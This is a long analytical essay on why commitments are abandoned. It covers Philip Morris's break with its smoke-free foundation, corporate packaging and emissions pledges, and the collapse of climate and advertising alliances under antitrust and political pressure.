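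It is unclear whether leaving saved Philip Morris money. Six years of the pledge remained after 2023. At the maximum of $35 million a year, the company would have owed another $210 million, far more than the $122.5 million it paid to leave. But if it could have kept paying the minimum of $17.5 million a year, it would have owed only $105 million, spread over six years. In any case, $140 million was only about a day and a half of the company's revenue.

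In May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. It promised never again to take money from companies that sell tobacco or non-medicinal nicotine, and began to avoid the term "smoke-free" because cigarette companies used it. In June the WHO repeated that it would not work with the foundation and again advised others not to.

The foundation laid off Douglas in June 2025, after 20 months. It also cut other jobs and gave up its physical headquarters.

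### How long the money will last

The tax returns show how the foundation's finances changed. These figures, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica's *Global Action To End Smoking Inc*.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Assets at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 62.0 |
| 2020 | 45.0 | 46.3 | 60.0 |
| 2021 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 61.0 |
| 2022 | 17.5 | 38.3 | 40.1 |
| 2023 | 140.0 | 31.7 | 152.1 |
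| 2024 | 0.04 | 29.3 | 129.3 |

From 2017 to 2023, Philip Morris gave the foundation about $407 million, or 42% of what it had first pledged. The foundation was in financial trouble well before the split. In 2022 it spent more than twice what it received and lost a third of its assets. At that rate, it would have run out of money in about two more years. Its board therefore had its own reasons to want a large final payment, regardless of what Douglas wanted.

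The foundation attracted almost no money from other donors, receiving $35,317 in contributions in 2024 and less than $6,000 in 2025. It put most of its remaining money into corporate bonds and US government securities, and Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* reports that its investments earned around $5.7 million in dividends and interest in 2025. Even so, its assets fell from $129.3 million to $115.4 million that year.

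The foundation's assets fell by $13.9 million in 2025, which, together with its investment income, suggests that it spent around $19.6 million. If it keeps spending that much and earns the same return of about 4.7% on what is left, the money will last about seven years, until around the end of 2032. If the assets instead kept falling by $13.9 million a year, they would last a little over eight years, into 2034, but that is slightly too optimistic because a smaller portfolio earns less.

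The 2025 cuts helped Global Action to End Smoking. Its assets had fallen by $22.8 million in 2024, and at that rate the money would have run out around the end of 2030. But the foundation has said that the reorganisation ensured it could continue until it had achieved its mission of ending smoking. That is true only if smoking ends in the early 2030s, new donors appear, or the foundation cuts its spending by more than two thirds and lives on its investment income. It has hired a chief fundraiser and now asks the public for donations.

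### What happened to the grantees

The foundation's grant payments fell from $27.7 million in 2022 to $13.1 million in 2025, and the number of grants fell from 60 to 38. These figures come from Expose Tobacco's *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it’s Shrinking* (2026), a brief by the tobacco industry watchdog STOP. A foundation with no new income has to ration its grants, though more researchers may also be refusing the money, as STOP speculates. Grants approved for later payment fell from $29.5 million to $1.4 million over the same period, so even the organisations that still receive money can't count on it for long.

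The cuts were uneven. Knowledge-Action-Change, a British organisation that promotes harm reduction and has received grants since 2017, got $2.3 million in 2024 and $2.6 million in 2025. Its share of all grant payments rose from 12% to 20%. A harm reduction research centre linked to the University of Catania in Italy, the largest recipient to date, also remained a grantee.

Farming projects in Malawi did worse. The foundation had set up a subsidiary there to help tobacco farmers move to other crops, and gave it about $1.7 million in 2024. In February 2025 the board decided to dissolve the subsidiary. The loss to farmers is hard to judge because Expose Tobacco's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025) cites research that found many farmers in Malawi's tobacco-growing areas had never heard of the foundation's projects. The foundation still pays a Malawian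 consultancy to train health workers in harm reduction and helping smokers quit.

The foundation also stopped funding Euromonitor, a market research company that had worked on the foundation's Tobacco Transformation Index. The index ranked the largest tobacco companies by their progress towards safer products. Critics had objected to the industry's involvement in the index, so the foundation may have wanted to distance itself from the companies, although ending the funding could also look like a favour to them.

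Independence did attract some new partners, though the foundation had far less money to offer them by then. The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, accepted a grant in 2024 to study how to help poor people quit smoking. The lead researcher told STAT that the institute would not have considered working with the foundation before the split. Northwell Health, a large hospital system in New York, took a grant of $169,195 in 2025, and Global Action to End Smoking announced a grant to the University of Chicago in September 2026.

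### A lobby group or an independent charity

The Bath researchers describe the foundation as a scientific lobby group that serves the tobacco industry. In 2023, while Philip Morris was still funding the foundation, they published a study of its work and found that the work resembled the industry's earlier attempts to influence science. In their account, the foundation produced research and opinion that suited the industry, obscured the industry's involvement, paid others to criticise unfavourable science and promoted the industry's credibility.

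Tobacco Tactics gives more examples of the foundation and the company acting in parallel. In January 2019, both used strikingly similar words to call for the tobacco industry and its opponents to work together. That April, when Hong Kong was considering a ban on newer nicotine and tobacco products, Philip Morris and Knowledge-Action-Change both submitted arguments against it.

Such parallels are weaker evidence than they first appear, because anyone who sincerely believes that heated tobacco saves smokers' lives would oppose a ban on it, with or without instructions from Philip Morris. The critics also have a funder that has taken a side in the dispute. Bloomberg Philanthropies funds STOP and, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, has put $300 million into the campaign against e-cigarettes. This funding doesn't make the critics wrong, and their financial figures come from tax returns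 that anyone can check. But their interpretation of those grants' purpose deserves the same scrutiny as the foundation's own.

The foundation argues that the split made it independent. Douglas told STAT that the agreement made Philip Morris "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away." His allies say the tobacco industry now has no more influence over the foundation than carmakers have over the Ford Foundation. In terms of resource dependence, they have a point, because Philip Morris can no longer threaten to withhold anything it promised the foundation. Critics answer that the money still came from cigarettes. A Reuters report carried by Asian Trader, *Formerly Philip Morris-backed foundation severs ties with nicotine industry*, quotes the head of one anti-smoking group, who called the claim of independence "ludicrous" after such a large payment.

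The foundation's stated policy is to refuse tobacco money, but its bylaws don't forbid accepting it. The bylaws also let the foundation exchange information with any third party. Staff must disclose an investment in a tobacco company only if they own at least 5% of it. Heidi Goldstein, who replaced Douglas as the foundation's leader, was already its general counsel in 2020, when Philip Morris was still funding it.

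A more useful test is whether the foundation has said anything since the split that would hurt Philip Morris. Some critics wanted Douglas to call on the company to stop selling cigarettes. He declined, saying an overnight halt was unrealistic and would create a black market. He did support banning menthol cigarettes and reducing the nicotine in all cigarettes until they are no longer addictive, and he cited this as proof that he would oppose the industry. But in the United States, such rules would cost Philip Morris International little, since it sells no cigarettes there, and they might lead some smokers to switch to its ZYN pouches.

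The evidence shows fairly clearly that the foundation still agrees with Philip Morris, its former funder, about harm reduction, but not that the company still directs its work. The foundation has kept funding the same grantees, which it might do with or without the company's direction, since people who believed in those projects before the split would presumably still believe in them.

### Why Philip Morris stopped paying

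The company has said very little about its reasons. It told Reuters that the split was mutual and wished the foundation success. Its financial results list the $140 million charge without explaining it. Most of what is known about Douglas's part in the negotiations comes from his own account, and neither side has published the terms. Expose Tobacco's *Foundation For A Smoke-Free World Tax Return Suggests Little Has Changed* (2024) criticizes the foundation for not disclosing what Philip Morris got in return.

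Stanton Glantz, a retired professor of medicine and long-standing critic of the industry, offers the best-known explanation in *Global Action to End Smoking (formerly Foundation for a Smoke Free World)* (2025), which he acknowledges is a guess. He thinks the company decided that the foundation wasn't worth the money because health authorities around the world would not accept it. The refusals are well documented, but nobody has shown that they caused the decision. The WHO turned the foundation down in 2017, and Philip Morris still paid the full $80 million in 2019. If Glantz is right, the company must have waited a few years to see whether other health bodies would be more welcoming. That is plausible, since the first cut came after the failed approach to the WHO and the loss of several partners.

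Another possible reason is that the company could increasingly promote its products without the foundation. Philip Morris International's *2022 Philip Morris Annual Report* (2023) describes how the company expanded in the American market in 2022 with two large deals, buying Swedish Match and agreeing to take full control of IQOS in the United States from April 2024. Payments to the foundation fell to their minimum in the same year. By then the company had products with FDA authorisation and could put its case to the regulator directly. But this is an inference from timing, and it can't explain why the company had already cut the pledge in 2020.

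Douglas's demand for a clean break can explain when the pledge ended and why it ended with a lump sum, but not the earlier cuts, because Philip Morris had withdrawn most of the annual funding before he arrived. Most likely, the company had been losing interest for at least three years, probably because the foundation had brought it so little recognition, and Douglas then offered it a respectable way out.

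## When a sustainability pledge becomes expensive to keep

Philip Morris had promised money, which it could pay in regular instalments. When a company promises to change its own packaging or emissions, the costs are usually spread less evenly. The company wins praise when it announces the target, but it may pay most of the costs near the deadline, when it has to buy more expensive materials or replace equipment. By then the chief executive who made the promise may have left.

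### How a sincere company can end up leaving

Suppose a company is considering a five-year packaging pledge (the figures here are invented). It expects the pledge to bring goodwill worth $30 million in the first year and to cost $40 million over the last two. Its managers also care enough about plastic waste to spend $15 million on reducing it for no return. Signing therefore looks worth 30 + 15 − 40 = $5 million, so the company signs, intending to keep the pledge for all five years.

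Three years later, the company has already received the goodwill. Finishing is now worth $15 million − $40 million, a loss of $25 million. If leaving would do $10 million of damage to its reputation, the company loses $15 million less by leaving, even though its managers care about waste as much as before.

More generally, let P be the praise for signing, v the value that managers place on the result, C the cost of delivering it and L the damage from leaving. The company signs if P + v ≥ C, but later stays only if L + v ≥ C. If L is less than P, some companies will sign sincerely and later leave. A cynical company could anticipate this and sign intending to leave, for a gain of $20 million.

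Companies seem to be praised more for setting targets than they are penalized for missing them. Jiang, Kim and Lu, in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), studied 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Announcing the targets had brought significantly better press and higher environmental scores. Of these companies, 88 missed their targets and another 320 stopped mentioning them. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and the companies that failed suffered no significant loss in share price, press or scores.

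A company can also set a later deadline, which delays the cost and may bring new praise. When 2020 came, the airline Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. By then, Finnair had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

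### What investors think a pledge will cost

Investors react to a pledge before its deadline. *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* (Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn, 2011) examined share prices around 117 announcements between 1993 and 2008. In 74, a company joined the EPA's Climate Leaders programme; in 23, a member announced its goal for cutting emissions; and 20 concerned Ceres, a network whose members endorse general environmental principles.

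When companies announced that they were joining Climate Leaders, their shares fell by an average of 1.0% over the surrounding three days, relative to what the market's movements would predict. They fell by another 1.1% when a company announced its goal. The average loss on joining was about $3 billion per company, because the largest companies tended to see the largest falls. Joining Ceres had no significant effect, perhaps because its principles were too general for investors to price.

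These results exclude announcements from the autumn of 2008, when the financial crisis made share prices extremely volatile. Including them shrinks the average fall across all three groups from 0.73% to 0.20%, which is not statistically significant. But a later paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), also found that share prices fell, in this case after 2,417 announcements of emissions targets. The falls were larger for companies with more credible plans, and the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more. Investors apparently react to the targets they expect a company to meet.

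If so, a serious pledge looks like a loss to shareholders from the first day, even after counting the goodwill. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies make such pledges because some expect to benefit later, once governments regulate emissions, and because some executives' pay depends on environmental goals. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn found that companies were more likely to join Climate Leaders if activist shareholders had filed climate resolutions, or if their rules gave shareholders little power over managers.

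A new chief executive inherits the cost of a pledge without having received the credit for making it, and can blame the target on a predecessor. Companies in Climate Leaders gave themselves almost seven years, on average, to reach their goals. Of the 15 chief executives whose tenure is listed in *Action in the Backlash Era* (Cooper, 2026), seven had held the job for six years or less. A seven-year goal falling due at any of those seven companies would have been set under a previous chief executive.

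### Which companies drop out

Callery (2021), in *Join In... and Drop Out?*, directly studied departures from a voluntary programme, using companies that took part in CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which collects companies' reports of their own emissions. He proposed that transparency (how much a company discloses), effort (how much work it puts in) and achievement (what it accomplishes) commit a company to such a programme, and estimated how each affected the likelihood of dropping out. Callery concluded that transparency and effort were powerful reasons to stay, but did not describe achievement as equally powerful.

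The calculation above offers a possible explanation. Work already done reduces the remaining cost, and a company that has published its figures for years will find it more embarrassing to stop. However, companies that mean to stay may disclose more and work harder from the start, in which case their effort reflects commitment rather than causing it. CDP is also an imperfect test of the timing problem, because annual emissions disclosure doesn't lead up to one expensive deadline.

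*The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (2025) cites earlier research that associated longer target periods with significant cuts in emissions, which is some evidence against the idea that companies use distant deadlines to avoid paying. A company planning a deep cut may need more time. According to the same paper, however, companies choose their own targets, so the targets may not have caused the cuts, and some companies adopt long-term targets they never intend to meet.

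### The US Plastics Pact

The US Plastics Pact began in August 2020 with about 60 members and four targets for 2025. Walmart and Mars sat on its first advisory council, according to WWF's *US Plastics Pact launches to ignite change toward circular economy for plastic*. The U.S. Plastics Pact's *U.S. Pact 2023-24 Impact Report* records that membership later reached 129, including charities and public agencies as well as companies. Members accounted for a third of the country's plastic packaging by weight.

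They made progress, but much too slowly. These figures come mostly from the U.S. Plastics Pact's *2024-25 Impact Report* (2026).

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Target for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' plastic packaging that is reusable, recyclable or compostable | 47.7% | 50% | 54% | 100% |
| Average recycled or responsibly sourced bio-based content | 9.4% | 11% | 14% | 30% |
| Companies selling nothing on the Pact's list of problematic materials | – | 22% | 29% | 100% |

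The remaining target was to take "ambitious actions" to recycle or compost half of plastic packaging. The Pact puts the national recycling rate at 13.3%, using government data from 2018, the latest available.

At the pace of 2022 to 2024, average recycled content would reach 30% in about 2031, and all packaging would be reusable, recyclable or compostable in about 2039. These dates are uncertain because the membership changed. The plastic that members put on the market fell from 5.57 million tonnes in an earlier report to 3.58 million in 2024. If the companies with the worst packaging left, the averages would improve without any company changing its packaging.

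Meeting the target for recycled content was also becoming more expensive. In January 2025, S&P Global put the price of one common recycled plastic at 125 cents a pound, up from 74 cents a year earlier, while new plastic cost 39 cents. For a company using 100,000 tonnes of this plastic a year, going from 11% recycled content to 30% would have added about $36 million a year in costs. At the previous year's recycled price, with new plastic still at 39 cents, it would have added about $15 million.

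In 2024 the Pact announced targets for 2030. It kept the figures of 100%, 50% and 30%, and added a 30% cut in new plastic use and a goal of expanding reusable packaging. Food Dive reported that Walmart, Nestlé, Mars, Mondelēz and L'Oréal USA had left by the spring of 2025.

None of the five would tell Food Dive why it had left. Mars had said in 2024 that it was unlikely to fully meet its 2025 goals, partly because changes to design and infrastructure were taking longer than expected. Walmart said in February 2025 that it expected to miss its own. These statements are about missed targets, though press coverage often presents them as reasons for leaving. The clearest explanation came from a departing non-profit, the National Stewardship Action Council. Its director said that membership wasn't worth the time and that the Pact had begun asking the group to pay.

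### Whether the deadline drove them out

Cost seems a weak explanation for the companies' departure, even though they left in the year the targets fell due. The Pact had already postponed the deadline by five years, which should have made staying cheaper. It also had no obvious way to punish a member that missed a target, and it published only combined results. A company worried about the cost could have stayed, missed the target along with everyone else and avoided the headlines about leaving.

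Some members stayed, and more than a dozen of them, including Aldi and Kraft Heinz, committed until 2030, although most memberships run for a year at a time. These companies faced the same targets and market for recycled plastic as the companies that left.

Parts of the plan were also outside any one company's control. A food company can redesign a wrapper, but it can't make cities collect it or build the plants to recycle it. Crystal Bayliss, who now runs the Pact, wrote in Resource Recycling (2026) that "complex systems rarely transform on a five-year timeline." That is a good reason to postpone a target, but not necessarily to leave the group working on it.

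The companies may have needed the Pact less. Seven states have passed laws on extended producer responsibility (EPR), which make companies pay towards dealing with their packaging waste. Bayliss told Packaging Dive in 2026 that companies were concentrating on compliance and taking part in fewer other initiatives. All five companies belong to the EPR Leadership Forum, an industry group that Walmart helped found. This looks like the expected move from voluntary action to shaping the rules once regulation is certain. However, Kraft Heinz belongs to the forum and stayed in the Pact, so the new laws didn't force companies to choose between the two.

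Political pressure is a weaker explanation for these departures, because the five companies left months before five Republican state attorneys general criticized the Pact. Their October letter, the Florida Attorney General's *Antitrust and Consumer Protection Concerns* (2025), accused the Pact of possible antitrust violations and warned that members with unrealistic targets risked misleading consumers.

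I think the deadline explains the missed targets much better than it explains the departures. The companies more likely left because the Pact had become one more subscription, with harder targets, when they had to spend money complying with state laws anyway.

### How common is retreat?

Many companies have weakened their climate goals without leaving any climate group. *Corporate climate promises are collapsing as companies retreat from green goals*, an Environmental Health News summary of a Bloomberg investigation, names Coca-Cola, BP and FedEx among those that dropped or scaled back commitments, and links the trend to weaker regulation in the United States. But more than 4,000 companies have made climate pledges, so a few well-known cases are weak evidence about the rest.

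The consultants Kelly Cooper and Neil Hawkins followed 75 American and European companies across many industries from April 2024 to April 2025, in a study published in the Harvard Business Review in September 2025. They used public statements, policies and governance records to give each company one of seven codes, such as "increased commitments" or "coalition withdrawal", which meant that a company had left a coalition but kept its own programmes. They then sorted the companies into four groups.

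| Group | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Retreating | 13% |
| Holding, with no public reaffirmation | 40% |
| Reaffirming | 13% |
| Accelerating | 32% |

Cooper reports that only 6% eliminated real commitments and that 85% maintained or expanded theirs. But only 45% openly reaffirmed or expanded their commitments. The remaining 40%, the holding group, had stopped talking publicly about their programmes, which seemed unchanged. Some of these companies may be continuing the work while avoiding political attention, which people in the field call "greenhushing". Others may have stopped without announcing it, and it is hard to distinguish the two from public records.

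A second round, from May 2025 to January 2026, found almost the same overall balance between retreat and expansion, but 47% of the companies had moved from one group to another. This makes the first round less reassuring, because a company that looked committed one year could easily look doubtful the next. The 75 companies were also picked for variety, not at random, so the study is better evidence that retreat was far from universal than of its exact rate.

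### Telling an honest revision from abandonment

A company that revises a target honestly should say how far it got with the old one and what stood in the way. It should measure the new target in the same way, or explain why not, so that outsiders can compare the two. Most of all, it should keep spending and make some of the work due while the current chief executive is still in charge, because a new date may otherwise just leave the work to another successor.

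What the company does about the obstacle it blames also matters. If it says there are too few recycling plants, it could help pay for more or support a law that would. Lobbying against such a law would cast doubt on the excuse. In the 75-company study, the only companies that opposed sustainability policy were in the holding or retreating groups.

The Pact's own revision meets these standards fairly well. The Pact published its shortfalls, kept the old percentages, and changed one measure in a way that made its members look worse. In 2022, 92% of their packaging contained nothing on the list of problematic materials. The Pact then began counting companies instead, and Packaging Dive reported that only 22% of them sold nothing on the list in 2023. But by June 2026 the Pact had stopped listing its members on its website, which makes further departures harder to see.

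Finnair did worse than Walmart and Mars, which at least admitted early that they would miss their targets. Finnair dropped its old target without reporting the result, and setting new ones, however ambitious, doesn't make up for that.

It is less clear whether Nestlé abandoned the work or only the Pact. After leaving, it joined PepsiCo, Unilever and others in backing the 2030 Plastics Agenda for Business, a plan from the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, the charity behind the international network of plastics pacts. Marrow, reporting for Reuters, described the plan as "light on concrete targets". But consumer brands and retailers in the foundation's earlier global commitment cut their use of new plastic by 13% between 2018 and 2025 and quadrupled their share of recycled content, according to the foundation's *One year in, the 2030 Plastics Agenda is in motion*. These figures are also combined,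 so judging Nestlé would require comparing its own use of new and recycled plastic before and after it left the Pact.

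## Penalties for membership, and how departures spread

A packaging pledge becomes expensive when the company has to change its packaging. Belonging to an alliance can also become expensive for a reason unrelated to the pledged work, when outside opponents punish companies for being members. A company can often escape this penalty by resigning, even if it keeps doing everything it pledged.

Several climate alliances met this kind of opposition in the 2020s, mostly from Republican officials in the United States. The best known was the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group of banks that promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050.

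### How opponents make membership costly

A state can refuse to do business with members. In 2021 Texas passed SB 13, which stopped state bodies from investing in or contracting with financial companies that the state considered to be boycotting fossil fuels. Texas blacklisted BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. In March 2024 a Texas fund that supports public schools said it would withdraw about $8.5 billion from BlackRock. That was less than 0.1% of the roughly $10 trillion that BlackRock managed for clients, so the company could bear the lost fees. The greater danger was that many other states would do the same.

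BlackRock left its climate alliance in January 2025, and Texas took it off the blacklist that summer. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes a broader effort to win back the state's leaders, including a $30 million gift to train electrical workers. In February 2026, about a year after BlackRock left the alliance, a federal judge struck down SB 13, the law behind the blacklist. The judge found the law unconstitutionally broad and vague (Duckworth, Huber and Pierce, 2026, *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG "Boycott" Law*).

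Congressional inquiries can harm companies even without a new law or court ruling. A committee can demand a company's e-mails, question its executives in public and publish a report accusing it of wrongdoing. The company pays its lawyers whether or not the accusation is true, and anyone who wants to sue can use what the committee finds. Governments can also withdraw tax breaks from companies that belong to an alliance. But antitrust claims are probably the most serious threat, because they can lead to large damages and they challenge the act of joining itself.

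### The antitrust argument

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to certain restraints of trade, including some that each could lawfully adopt alone. For example, a bank may stop lending to coal mines whenever it likes. But if ten large banks agree to stop, the mines may have nowhere else to borrow, and a court could treat the agreement as an illegal boycott even if the banks acted out of concern for the climate.

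The usual answer is that climate alliances don't involve that sort of agreement. Members share a general goal, but each sets its own targets and chooses its own customers. This defence is strongest for a loose alliance. An alliance that required every member to stop financing coal by the same date would do more for the climate, if members complied, but would also look more like a boycott. Maxwell and colleagues wanted competition authorities to permit this kind of coordination.

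Texas and ten other states filed the leading American case in November 2024, using a less familiar version of the argument. They sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three asset managers that own large stakes in competing coal producers. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the states allege in their complaint that the three used those stakes together to press the producers to mine less coal, and that this raised the price of coal.

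An invented example shows why such an investor might gain. Two coal companies each sell 100 tonnes at $50 a tonne. Each tonne costs $40 to mine, so each company makes $1,000. Suppose the price rises by $1 for every 10 tonnes removed from the market. If only one company cuts its output to 90 tonnes, its profit falls to 90 × $11 = $990. If both cut to 90, each makes 90 × $12 = $1,080. Neither company wants to cut alone, but an investor with shares in both would like them to cut together.

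BlackRock responds that coal production fell because power stations had been buying less coal for years, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. Another objection to the states' theory is economic. Large index funds own shares in power companies as well as mines, so a higher coal price helps their mining shares but hurts their power company shares.

### Where the Texas case stands

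In August 2025 the judge let the main claims proceed. At that stage the states had to show only that their allegations were plausible. He cited the three companies' decisions to join climate groups in the same period, their public commitments, and their votes against directors of coal companies. He also counted their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a possible sign of an agreement. But he acknowledged that the states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy, and ESG Today reports that he called the circumstantial evidence "a close call".

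Even so, the ruling made membership riskier for companies with no interest in coal. These alliances existed to get competitors to sign the same public pledge in the same year, and a federal court now accepted doing so as part of the evidence for a conspiracy.

Vanguard settled in February 2026. It admitted nothing and paid $29.5 million, a small sum for a company that manages trillions of dollars. The other terms matter more here. Under the Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), Vanguard agreed to leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a United Nations-backed network of investors. For five years, Vanguard and its American subsidiaries may not take part in any organisation that campaigns for specific emissions targets or requires its members to make climate commitments, so Vanguard cannot rejoin such a group until 2031 even if the political danger disappears.

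Vanguard also has to hand over its communications with several climate groups, which the states could use against the remaining defendants. BlackRock and State Street have kept fighting the case. In March 2026 they asked the judge to dismiss claims based on what people paid for electricity, arguing that too many other companies and decisions stood between their investments and a household's bill. They were still making that argument in May.

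Insurers had reacted to the same kind of threat earlier. Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in March 2023 and publicly cited the antitrust risk of acting collectively. Other large insurers left within weeks, and the alliance closed in 2024.

### How one departure can lead to others

A penalty doesn't affect every member equally, because some do more business in Texas or have more cautious lawyers. Members also watch each other, because once well-known companies have left, the alliance gives the rest less credibility and opponents can single them out more easily.

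The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his main example. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person does. In an alliance, a bank's threshold is the number of other banks that must leave before it does.

Suppose ten banks have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The bank with a threshold of 0 leaves without waiting for anyone. That departure is enough for the bank with a threshold of 1 to leave, two departures are enough for the next bank, and so on until all ten have gone.

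If the second bank's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, the first bank still leaves, but every other bank needs to see at least two departures before it follows. The cascade stops after one departure, with nine banks still in the alliance.

| Thresholds of the ten banks | Average | Banks that leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |

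The two groups of banks are almost equally committed, yet one alliance collapses and the other stays almost intact. Someone who saw only the outcomes would probably conclude that the first group had never cared about the climate and that the second had one bad member. Granovetter argued that collective outcomes are a poor guide to what individuals want.

The model also suggests why a modest penalty can be enough to break up an alliance. Suppose membership of the second alliance is worth $1 million less to each remaining bank every time another bank leaves. A new legal risk that costs every member $1 million then has the same effect on a bank as one more departure, so each threshold above zero falls by one. The thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and all ten banks leave. The penalty would not have driven out the other nine while the alliance was intact, but it lowered their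 thresholds enough for the first departure to set off the rest.

An alliance in this position would do better to find the bank closest to leaving and give it a reason to stay, since reassuring the most loyal member would achieve little.

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The banking alliance began in 2021 and had nearly 150 members at its peak. ESG Dive (2025) gives most of the following sequence.

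| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to early January 2025 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase leave |
| By the end of January | Canada's six largest banks leave |
| April | The alliance loosens its rules on targets |
| July and early August | HSBC and Barclays leave, followed by UBS |
| 27 August | The alliance pauses its work and proposes to stop having members |
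| 3 October | The remaining members vote for the change and the alliance closes |

The American banks left between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration. Jessop's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance folds after mass exodus by members* reports that some lawmakers had been alleging that membership broke antitrust law. The incoming administration was likely to be more sympathetic to that view than its predecessor.

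In April the alliance dropped its requirement that members set targets strictly in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. This made the pledge easier to keep but did little to reduce the legal risk, which came from membership itself. It may also have made membership less useful to banks that wanted to show they met a demanding standard. HSBC, Barclays and UBS all left after the change.

The alliance's technical work survived the October vote. Its guidance on setting targets is still available, and a new version refers to banks in general instead of the alliance's members. A bank can follow it without joining anything. But the common public commitment is gone. It had allowed outsiders to see which banks had made the promise and hold them to it.

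### Whether the banks followed each other

The order of the exits looks like a cascade. The most exposed banks left first, then their Canadian neighbours, then large banks in Europe. Barclays provided some direct evidence of this when it left in August 2025, saying that most of the global banks had gone and that the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans. That explanation is consistent with a threshold, where members leave once enough others have gone, but it could also be a convenient excuse.

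The banks could have left in the same order without copying one another. The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that people in the street who open their umbrellas at the same moment are reacting to the rain. The six American banks faced the same election result and the same hostile officials, and the Texas case against the asset managers had begun only days before the first bank resigned. All six left within about a month, and each might have done so even if the other five had stayed.

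The Canadian exits are better evidence of a cascade, because Texas officials had less power over these banks, which left within weeks of their American competitors. But several of them have large businesses in the United States, so they could still have faced penalties there. Several large Japanese banks left in March, and HSBC left in July, more than five months after the Canadians. Boards can be slow to decide, so the delay doesn't rule out a cascade, but it suggests that HSBC was weighing something besides the number of earlier departures.

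The simplest version of the model also does not fit the numbers. The fifteen banks in the table made up only about a tenth of the alliance's peak membership. Most members had not resigned when the alliance closed, even after the Japanese departures. Most remaining members never had to decide whether to leave, because the vote ended membership for everyone.

A better version of the model would give some departures more weight than others. Granovetter allowed for this, since people may be influenced more by friends than by strangers. JPMorgan's exit presumably mattered more to Barclays than a small cooperative bank's would have. With weights, the loss of fifteen very large banks could easily cause an alliance of 150 to collapse. But an analyst who chooses the weights after the event can make the model fit almost any sequence of departures.

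A stronger test would compare banks that had similar business in the United States but different ties to the early leavers. If the banks with closer ties left sooner, that would be good evidence that departures spread. Without such a comparison, the most reasonable reading is that political pressure caused the American exits and imitation probably contributed to the later ones.

### The asset managers' alliance comes back

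The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) reacted differently when its largest member, BlackRock, left. It suspended its work just afterward, in January 2025. It stopped tracking what members did and removed its commitment statement, its list of members and their targets from its website, according to Ropes & Gray's *NZAM updates signatory requirements*.

In the threshold model, a suspension can stop a cascade, because a company has little reason to resign from a group that isn't operating, and opponents have no current list of members to attack. NZAM used its suspension to rewrite its terms.

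The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (2026) relaunched on 25 February with more than 250 members, down from about 325 before the suspension. The new statement cut the number of promised actions from ten to seven. Members set targets independently and report on them every year. ESG Dive reports that the statement no longer mentions reaching net zero by 2050 and that it reflects some of the antitrust criticism, for example by stressing that members' actions depend on their clients.

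Few American companies came back, but Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026) names the European and UK arms of T. Rowe Price and Wellington Management among the members. State Street's European entities also joined, while the parent company was defending itself in Texas. These companies joined where membership was legally safer and more of their clients wanted it, so they evidently did not object to the alliance itself. More than 50 large investors, with $3.7 trillion between them, had publicly asked asset managers to take part.

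The relaunch saved the organisation but weakened its commitments. Ben Cushing of the Sierra Club warned that the new version would be largely symbolic if companies could cite it without changing how they invest. Loose commitments make an alliance harder to sue, but they also make it harder to tell whether a member has broken them.

Alliances whose members are harder to threaten have fared better. Export credit agencies are public or government-backed bodies that help exporters with loans and insurance, and a Texas blacklist has little effect on a European government agency. Sustainability Online's *Net-zero committed portfolios up by 58%, NZECA report finds* (2026) reports that the portfolios covered by their net-zero alliance grew by 58%, to $376 billion. The comparison is loose, though, because these agencies also answer to governments with their own climate policies.

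### Advertisers: winning in court was not enough

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) helped companies keep their advertisements away from harmful online content. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, launched it in 2019 to develop common standards. Because platforms depend on advertising revenue, the standards also gave them a financial reason to remove such content.

X, formerly Twitter, sued the federation and several large advertisers in August 2024, alleging that they had used GARM to organise a boycott that cost it billions of dollars. The Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives had already investigated GARM. AdNews' *Elon Musk and advertisers make up* (2026) quotes the committee's finding that GARM and its members had "organised boycotts" against platforms and news organisations they disliked. Within days of the lawsuit, the federation shut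 GARM down, saying the allegations had drained its resources.

In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed X's case because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers. But when the federation and X settled their dispute in July, the federation said it would neither revive GARM nor create anything similar, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). X continued its appeal against ten advertisers, and MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department sided with X in August.

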